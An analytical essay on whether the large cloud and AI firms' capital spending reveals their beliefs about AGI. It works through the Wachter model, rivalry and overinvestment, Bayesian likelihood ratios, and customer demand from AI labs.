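The Wachter model resembles models of rare disasters, but with booms in place of disasters, and economists have had this problem with those models too. Chen, Dou and Kogan (2019), in *Measuring “Dark Matter” in Asset Pricing Models*, pointed out that the likelihood and size of a rare disaster are hard to estimate from economic data alone. Economists often infer them from share prices instead, by assuming that the model is right. Astronomers similarly infer dark matter from the motion of stars because they can't observe it directly.

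Chen and colleagues proved that the more a model relies on such inferences, the less likely statistical tests are to reject it when it is wrong. They also warned that economists may attribute beliefs to people who had little evidence on which to base them. They didn't examine models that infer beliefs from investment, but the difficulty is much the same, because nobody has a record of past AI booms from which to estimate how often they occur.

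### Bubbles, early building and rivalry

Wachter and Wachter acknowledge several ways their estimate could be misleading about what AI will do or what the firms believe. The firms' beliefs are harder to infer than they seem.

In a bubble, managers may share an exaggerated view of AI, as they did of fiber-optic cable in the late 1990s, and invest in capacity that customers don't want. The productivity boom would not happen, but the spending would still show what the managers believed. It might not show this if they invested without calculating at all. When a listener on the call suggested that the paper simply assumes rational investment, Jessica Wachter agreed and said it would be a problem for the argument if firms are investing "because they just want to invest".

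Some of the spending may be preparation for future booms, which affects what it implies about firms' beliefs. Wachter and Wachter list this caveat in slides from May 2026 as "boom-size vs. boom-probability conflation", and the paper says that allowing for it would make the estimate "somewhat lower". The reduction could be larger than that suggests. If firms expected a 50% chance of another boom while they were building, the same capital would be consistent with a 1.9-fold boom that had already happened and a 50% chance of another the same size. The estimated productivity gain would then fall from 169% to 89%.

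The missing companies and the late buildup both raise the estimate, and according to the slides they outweigh this caveat, making the overall case stronger. The slides add that reassigning some of the spending to future booms leaves the total commitment unchanged. These points are a fair defense of the claim that something large must justify the investment, but they don't show how likely the firms think that something is. The probability could be anywhere from a few percent to near certainty.

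Windfall Trust's *Brief #13*, a newsletter on the economics of AI, treats the firms' choices as a good measure of their beliefs and mainly questions whether those beliefs are accurate. It also warns that the productivity estimate would be too high if firms were overbuilding or rushing to preempt rivals in a winner-take-all race. Such a rush also distorts the measure of belief, since a firm may be spending to take customers from its rivals rather than because it expects the whole sector to grow.

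Signed contracts also make it harder to infer a company's beliefs about AI from its spending. Part of the estimate of Amazon's spending in 2027 comes from OpenAI's commitment to use about two gigawatts of Amazon's Trainium AI chips and Anthropic's commitment to secure up to five. Alphabet has agreed to supply customers with several gigawatts of its own chips, with most of the revenue due in 2027. A cloud company with such a contract has to believe that its customer will pay, but it can leave forecasting AI's future to the customer and the customer's investors.

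Some factors would make the estimate too low. A firm with monopoly power invests less than a competitive one to keep prices up, so the same spending would imply that it expects a bigger boom. Cautious managers may also underinvest. Windfall Trust notes that firms may be unable to get as much computing power as they want, in which case their spending understates their expectations.

### One firm at a time

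The most serious caveat is that in a winner-take-all market, the shares that firms expect to win may add up to more than the whole market. Wachter and Wachter cite Dasgupta and Stiglitz on overinvestment in research races, and accept that in that case total spending would overstate the productivity gain that any consistent set of beliefs could support.

In reply, they suppose that each firm acts as if it will be the only survivor in 2027 and ignores its rivals. They apply the formula to each firm separately and find that the implied booms are still large. The table gives their results in order of size. The last column comes from a different calculation, explained below.

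| Firm | Spending in 2022 | Spending in 2024–27 | Implied productivity multiple | Expected share of the five firms' 2022 business that would fit with no boom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $64 billion | $700 billion | 2.0 | 82% |
| Meta | $31 billion | $441 billion | 2.5 | 49% |
| Alphabet | $31 billion | $579 billion | 3.1 | 62% |
| Microsoft | $24 billion | $534 billion | 3.6 | 56% |
| Oracle | $5 billion | $198 billion | 6.1 | 20% |
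| All five | $155 billion | $2,452 billion | 2.7 | 269% |

The firms' multiples probably differ more because of their 2022 spending than because of their beliefs, so it would be strange to conclude that Oracle expects a boom three times as large as Amazon does. Amazon has the largest budget but the lowest multiple, because its 2022 spending included many warehouses. Oracle has the highest multiple because it spent only $4.5 billion in 2022. Using that figure instead of the rounded one raises its multiple from 6.1 to 6.7.

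The five separate estimates also can't all be below the combined estimate of 2.7, which is their average weighted by each firm's 2022 spending. If rivalry had inflated every firm's budget, it would have inflated every estimate in the table too. If a third of the spending were due to rivalry, the combined estimate would fall to 1.9.

The assumption of a sole survivor further weakens the reply, because a firm that outlives its rivals can take over their customers and would then need more capital even if AI productivity never improved. Amazon's 2022 spending was enough to maintain $256 billion of capital, and the model implies that it now wants about $510 billion. The five firms together had $620 billion. Amazon would therefore want $510 billion even if it expected no boom, provided it thought it would end up with 82% of the business that the five shared in 2022.

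The last column shows the same calculation for the other firms. Each could justify its spending by expecting to win less than the whole of the old market. Their expected shares add up to 269%, so they couldn't all be right, but this is the kind of overinvestment the reply was supposed to address.

The column is not a realistic description of what the firms think. Amazon can't expect to take over Meta's offices, and the rapid growth of cloud revenue suggests that the market is expanding. A mixture of market growth and overlapping expectations is more plausible. If AI productivity rose 1.5-fold and the firms' expected shares added up to 179%, the model would again give $1,667 billion of capital. The budgets alone can't show how much of the increase comes from a larger market and how much comes from five companies that each hope to win it.

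## How far spending should change an observer's estimate

An observer may still learn something about a company's beliefs from its budget. How much they learn depends on how often a company that doubted AGI would have spent the same amount. People who treat capital spending as a forecast of AGI usually assume that such a company would almost never have done so.

### Capital spending as a forecast

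The blogger Tomas Pueyo made that assumption openly in *When Will We Make God?* in late 2025. He argued that the big cloud companies wouldn't be investing so much if they thought AGI was 10, 20 or 30 years away. To check this, he listed executives' own forecasts, which ranged from one to ten years, with most between two and five.

The list of forecasts gives Pueyo less support than it seems to. The shortest forecasts came from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Amodei, who all run AI labs. Of the five big spenders, only Google is represented; the list has nobody from Amazon, Microsoft, Meta or Oracle. Google's Pichai expected AGI a little after 2030, and Hassabis spoke of five to ten years. Pueyo also grants in a footnote that revenue could justify the investment, though he considers revenue and AGI entangled.

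A firm can also expect AGI to be decades away and still see a sizable chance that it arrives early. Suppose a firm thinks AGI has the same chance of arriving each year until it does, and an even chance of arriving within 30 years. These beliefs imply an 11% chance that it arrives within five years. In the worked example, an 11% chance justifies the $150 billion program as a whole, which breaks even at 4.5%, but not its last $50 billion, which breaks even at 15%.

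In *AI CapEx Now Hinges on Deus ex machina*, Cahn imagined a "market-implied" probability of AGI that depends on total data center spending and a "science-implied" one that comes from researchers' reasoning. In 2025 he thought the two were moving apart. Companies were proposing data centers that only AGI could justify, while prominent researchers were moving their forecasts later and GPT-5 had been only a modest improvement.

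Cahn's scientific evidence is now out of date, since METR found AI progress at Anthropic speeding up in 2026. The market-implied probability has a more lasting problem, because if Cahn was right about the companies' motives, the biggest spenders don't need AGI to justify their budgets. He thought Microsoft and Amazon were mostly betting on the adoption of existing AI, while Oracle, Meta and the data center company CoreWeave were betting on AGI. Yet Amazon and Microsoft plan to spend $390 billion in 2026, nearly twice as much as Meta and Oracle combined. Microsoft's spending has also grown faster than Meta's since 2022, rising about sevenfold compared with about four and a half times.

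*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) is a survey of forecasting methods written for the research organization RAND. Language models drafted most of the text, and the researchers directed, checked and revised it. The survey describes big technology firms' investment as an "implicit forecast" and stresses that the firms have "skin in the game". It cites a February 2025 figure of more than $300 billion a year, and spending has more than doubled since then.

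A firm with money at stake has reason to calculate carefully, but an observer still has to work out what it was calculating. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge much of this difficulty. The firms that spend the most also tend to make the boldest predictions, so their predictions and their budgets aren't independent evidence. Some firms may spend because losing to a rival would be catastrophic, and others because they have few other investments as attractive.

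### The likelihood ratio

*Bayesian updating* is the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. The observer starts with a *prior*, the probability before seeing the evidence, and ends with a *posterior*, the probability after seeing it. The evidence enters through the *likelihood ratio*, which is the chance of seeing it if the hypothesis is true divided by the chance of seeing it if the hypothesis is false:

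Posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that a particular firm considers AGI likely within ten years. Call such a firm a believer and any other firm a doubter. If believers spend heavily 90% of the time and doubters 10% of the time, the likelihood ratio for heavy spending is 9. The prior odds are 1 to 4, so if the firm spends heavily, the odds that it is a believer rise to 9 to 4, or a 69% chance.

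The same result is easier to see with 100 firms. Twenty are believers, and 18 of them spend heavily. The other 80 are doubters, and 8 of them spend heavily. So 18 of the 26 heavy spenders are believers.

Now suppose a lottery-like prize leads 60% of doubters to spend heavily. The believers still include 18 heavy spenders, but the doubters now include 48. The likelihood ratio falls to 1.5 and the posterior to 27%. Heavy spending is still evidence of belief, but it raises the observer's estimate by seven percentage points instead of 49.

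These rates are invented, and nobody has a sample of companies with known beliefs from which to measure them. An observer who thinks the rate for doubters is equally likely to be 10% or 60% should use the average of 35%, which gives a posterior of 39%. Pueyo in effect argues that the rate is close to zero. The rivalry and the lack of alternative investments that Sarma and colleagues describe both suggest it is higher.

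*Janus-Faced Technological Progress and the Arms Race* develops an extreme version of the rivalry argument. In many variants of its model, each firm spends as much as it can on its AI to stay ahead of the others, and the investment doesn't pay off for most of them. If real firms behaved this way, their budgets would depend on how much money they could raise. Believers and doubters with equal access to money would spend the same, so the likelihood ratio would be 1 and the observer should leave the estimate at 20%.

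Classifying spending only as heavy or modest ignores how much was spent. Suppose "heavy" means more than $100 billion a year, and that 45% of believers but only 15% of doubters spend more than $200 billion. A budget of $220 billion then has a likelihood ratio of 3, and the posterior is 43% instead of 27%. These percentages would fit the higher threshold for the last $50 billion in the worked example. But the higher posterior depends on the guess that doubters stop earlier, and contracts with customers could also lead a doubter to spend more than $200 billion.

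### What a budget can rule out

An observer who trusts a firm to maximize expected value can also set a lower bound on the success probability the firm has in mind. The budget alone sets a minimum only for the product of that probability, the win share and the prize, so the observer has to put the highest plausible values of the other two into the break-even formula.

The caps on the chance of winning and the prize have to be generous, or the firm's real estimate of success could be below the calculated minimum. Suppose the observer is sure that no firm expects more than a 50% chance of winning, or a prize of more than $20 trillion including any defensive loss. Spending $90 billion then implies that the firm puts the probability of success at 0.9% or higher. If the firm had committed to five years of such spending, with $450 billion at risk, the minimum would be 4.5%, compared with 22.5%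 using the win share and prize from the worked example.

If a firm puts $90 billion at risk, an observer can conclude that it thinks transformative AI is more likely than not only by being sure that its expected winnings if the technology arrived were no more than $180 billion. A 20% chance at a $900 billion prize has that expected value. That prize is less than a tenth of the one in the worked example, and an observer would need a strong reason to think the firm expected so little from a second industrial revolution. So a lower bound is mainly useful for excluding very small probabilities. A firm that fears ruin, as Kelly's gambler does, would need a higher probability than the formula gives.

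The spending is consistent with even a zero chance of success if ordinary customers would repay all of it. If they would repay 90% of the $150 billion, only $15 billion would be at risk, and under the generous caps the minimum probability would drop to 0.15%. An observer therefore has to know how much of the spending today's business can explain before concluding anything from the budgets.

### Customers as a rival explanation

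Late in 2026, demand from paying customers was strong. Microsoft disclosed quarterly revenue for its cloud business, Azure, for the first time, reporting $33.2 billion, up 48%, or nearly $11 billion, from a year earlier (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B*). Google Cloud's revenue grew by 103% to $30.7 billion, and its operating income rose from $3.6 billion to $11.1 billion (Xinhua, 2026, *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income*).

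Hood's remark that demand exceeds supply is weaker evidence by itself. Demand can exceed supply because a company charges too little, and Microsoft had also received less capacity from outside suppliers than it expected. But the shortage has lasted. Hood gave the same explanation for the spending in October 2025, when Microsoft planned to raise its AI capacity by more than 80% within a year, according to CRN's *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*. And underpricing doesn't fit Google Cloud's results, since its operating margin rose from about 24% to 36% while its revenue doubled.

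Those profits don't yet cover the spending. Gerut (2026), in *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*, reports that Alphabet spent $51.4 billion on capex in the third quarter, had free cash flow of minus $9.1 billion, and had raised $84.8 billion by selling shares in June. Its capex could reach $300 billion in 2027. At the 15% return used in the Wachter model, $300 billion of new equipment would have to earn about $45 billion a year after depreciation. Google Cloud's operating income, which tripled over the past year, is running at about $44 billion a year. It would have to double if all the new equipment were for the cloud and none of it replaced old machines. A board could approve that budget without believing in AGI, but it would have to believe that the cloud business will keep growing quickly.

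Part of Google Cloud's growth came from selling its TPU chips in complete systems. Haranas (2026) reported in *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’* that the unit's chief executive called these sales "a meaningful contributor". Buyers pay for these systems outright, so the revenue is real, but it isn't rent from Google's own data centers and may not recur.

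*the biggest bet in history*, a July 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that ordinary demand can't be enough to justify the spending. Using the Wachter figures, the author calculates that the five firms' equipment must bring in $667 billion a year before depreciation, equal to 8% of what Americans earn in jobs that AI could help with. If AI vendors kept a third of the savings, AI would have to raise productivity in those jobs by about 24%. The author concludes that the companies must believe AGI is coming soon.

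The firms' equipment already had to earn about $250 billion of the $667 billion before the boom, partly from warehouses and search. Excluding that amount lowers the required productivity gain to about 15%. The calculation also uses only American wages, though these companies sell worldwide. Most importantly, software that lets workers do 15% or even 24% more is far short of AI that matches people at nearly all cognitive work, so a firm could expect the first and still doubt the second.

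The author's better argument is that open-weight models sell for about a twentieth of the price of frontier models. If the open models caught up, AI could be very useful while its vendors still made little money. A cloud company has some protection because someone has to run the open models too, and Google Cloud's rising margin suggests that cheap competition hasn't hurt it so far.

### When the customers are AI labs

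Some of the demand comes from companies that are themselves betting on AGI. OpenAI and Anthropic account for about half of the roughly $2 trillion in unfilled orders at the big cloud companies, according to a report by The Information quoted in *Anthropic & OpemAI > half of $2 trillion in Cloud Co backlogs* (Parekh). *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports from the company's stock market filing that Anthropic alone owes at least $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft. Anthropic must pay whether or not it uses the capacity, but only as the cloud companies deliver it.

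If a lab orders computing power because it expects AGI, and a cloud company builds a data center to fill the order, the lab's belief helps explain the data center. But the cloud company only needs to trust that the lab will pay. An observer who treats the contract and the construction as separate signs of confidence in AGI would be counting the lab's belief twice.

The labs also have customers. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI's sales were running at nearly $50 billion a year at the end of September, and Anthropic's at $67 billion in the third quarter. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because Anthropic counts sales through cloud partners and OpenAI doesn't. Cloud Wars reports that OpenAI expected businesses to provide half of its revenue by the end of 2026, up from 40% at midyear.

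Together that is about $117 billion a year. Half of $2 trillion, spread over seven years, is about $143 billion a year. The labs' present sales would not cover these orders, even before salaries and other costs, but a few more years of growth could. Paying for them requires a much larger market for AI, which is a much weaker requirement than AGI.

This weakens the inference from the cloud companies' budgets. If customers' orders would lead 85% of doubters to spend heavily, the likelihood ratio is 1.06 and the posterior is 21%, one percentage point above the prior. Cloud customers' orders don't explain Meta's spending, because Meta has no cloud business on the scale of Azure or Google Cloud. It can, as Zuckerberg said, use spare computing power for advertising. Even so, Meta's $135 to $145 billion may be better evidence of belief in advanced AI than Microsoft's $170 billion.

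### Modest spending doesn't prove disbelief

If only the lottery argument applies, heavy spending is weak evidence of belief, but modest spending is still fairly strong evidence of doubt. If 90% of believers spend heavily, a company that doesn't is probably a doubter, even when many doubters spend heavily too. Modest spending is weak evidence of doubt only if believers often spend modestly. Each row of the table uses the same 20% prior.

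| Believers who spend heavily | Doubters who spend heavily | Posterior after heavy spending | Posterior after modest spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 69% | 3% |
| 90% | 60% | 27% | 6% |
| 70% | 60% | 23% | 16% |

Even people who expect AGI have reasons to limit their spending. Amodei limited Anthropic's orders because he feared bankruptcy, even though he was nearly certain of the technology. Others may doubt that they would win, or expect competition to eliminate the profits.

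A company can also bet heavily on AI while reporting low capex. Anthropic rents much of its computing power, so the data centers appear in other companies' capital spending. Capex can miss smaller bets across the economy too. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) compared large American companies' AI adoption with their capex as a share of revenue, and suggests that the two are largely unconnected because most of these companies buy AI as a cloud service. A bank that expected AGI next year might therefore spend nothing on data centers.

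Unlike most of the largest technology companies, Apple has not greatly increased its AI spending. Its caution might reflect doubts about AGI or a judgment that it can buy good models from whoever builds them, and an observer can't tell which from the budget alone.

Sometimes a company can't spend as fast as it wants. Microsoft forecast capex of more than $50 billion for the third quarter of 2026 but spent $45.2 billion. *Microsoft's cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending* (Herrera, 2026) reports that Hood attributed the shortfall partly to late deliveries of capacity from other companies. An observer who took the shortfall as a loss of confidence would have been misled.

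### From a firm's belief to AGI itself

Even if an observer knew exactly what a firm believes, the belief might be wrong. Its value as evidence about AGI therefore depends on how much more often firms hold it when AGI is close than when it is not.

Take an observer who gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving within ten years. Suppose 30% of firms would think AGI likely if it were coming, and 10% if it weren't. These figures average to the 20% prior used above. Learning for certain that one firm thinks AGI likely would raise the observer's estimate from 50% to 75%.

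Learning only that the firm spends heavily changes the estimate much less. If 90% of believers and 60% of doubters spend heavily, the observer would see heavy spending 69% of the time if AGI were coming and 63% of the time if it weren't, so the estimate would rise from 50% to 52%. If only 10% of doubters spent heavily, it would rise to 65%.

Several firms with the same belief are weaker evidence if they share sources. Five firms that reached the belief independently would raise the observer's estimate to 99.6%, but five that took it from the same public charts and the same few researchers would raise it only to 75%, the same as one firm would. An observer who has already studied those charts should raise the estimate even less, because the firms' belief mostly repeats evidence the observer already has.

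A company's private information should change an observer's estimate more than the size of its spending. A lab that can test unreleased models and measure how much they speed up its own research may know something outsiders don't. Google, Meta and Microsoft develop models themselves, whereas a company that mainly rents out computers may depend on what its customers tell it. So the belief of a company with a small budget could be better evidence than the belief of one that spends far more.

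Firms also have to predict profits, which is a different problem from predicting technology. As *the biggest bet in history* points out, the investors who paid for fiber-optic cable in the 1990s were right about the internet but still lost their money. A company could also be completely wrong about AGI and still do well from the data centers it built to pursue AGI, if ordinary customers used the capacity.

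Spending can also change the odds of AGI, whatever the spenders believe. More computing power has so far helped to produce better models, so even a data center built out of fear of a rival could bring AGI closer. But Cahn argues that the rush to scale up language models draws talent out of PhD programs and concentrates money on a single approach. He worries that this could make AGI less likely over the next ten to twenty years if AGI needs a scientific breakthrough.
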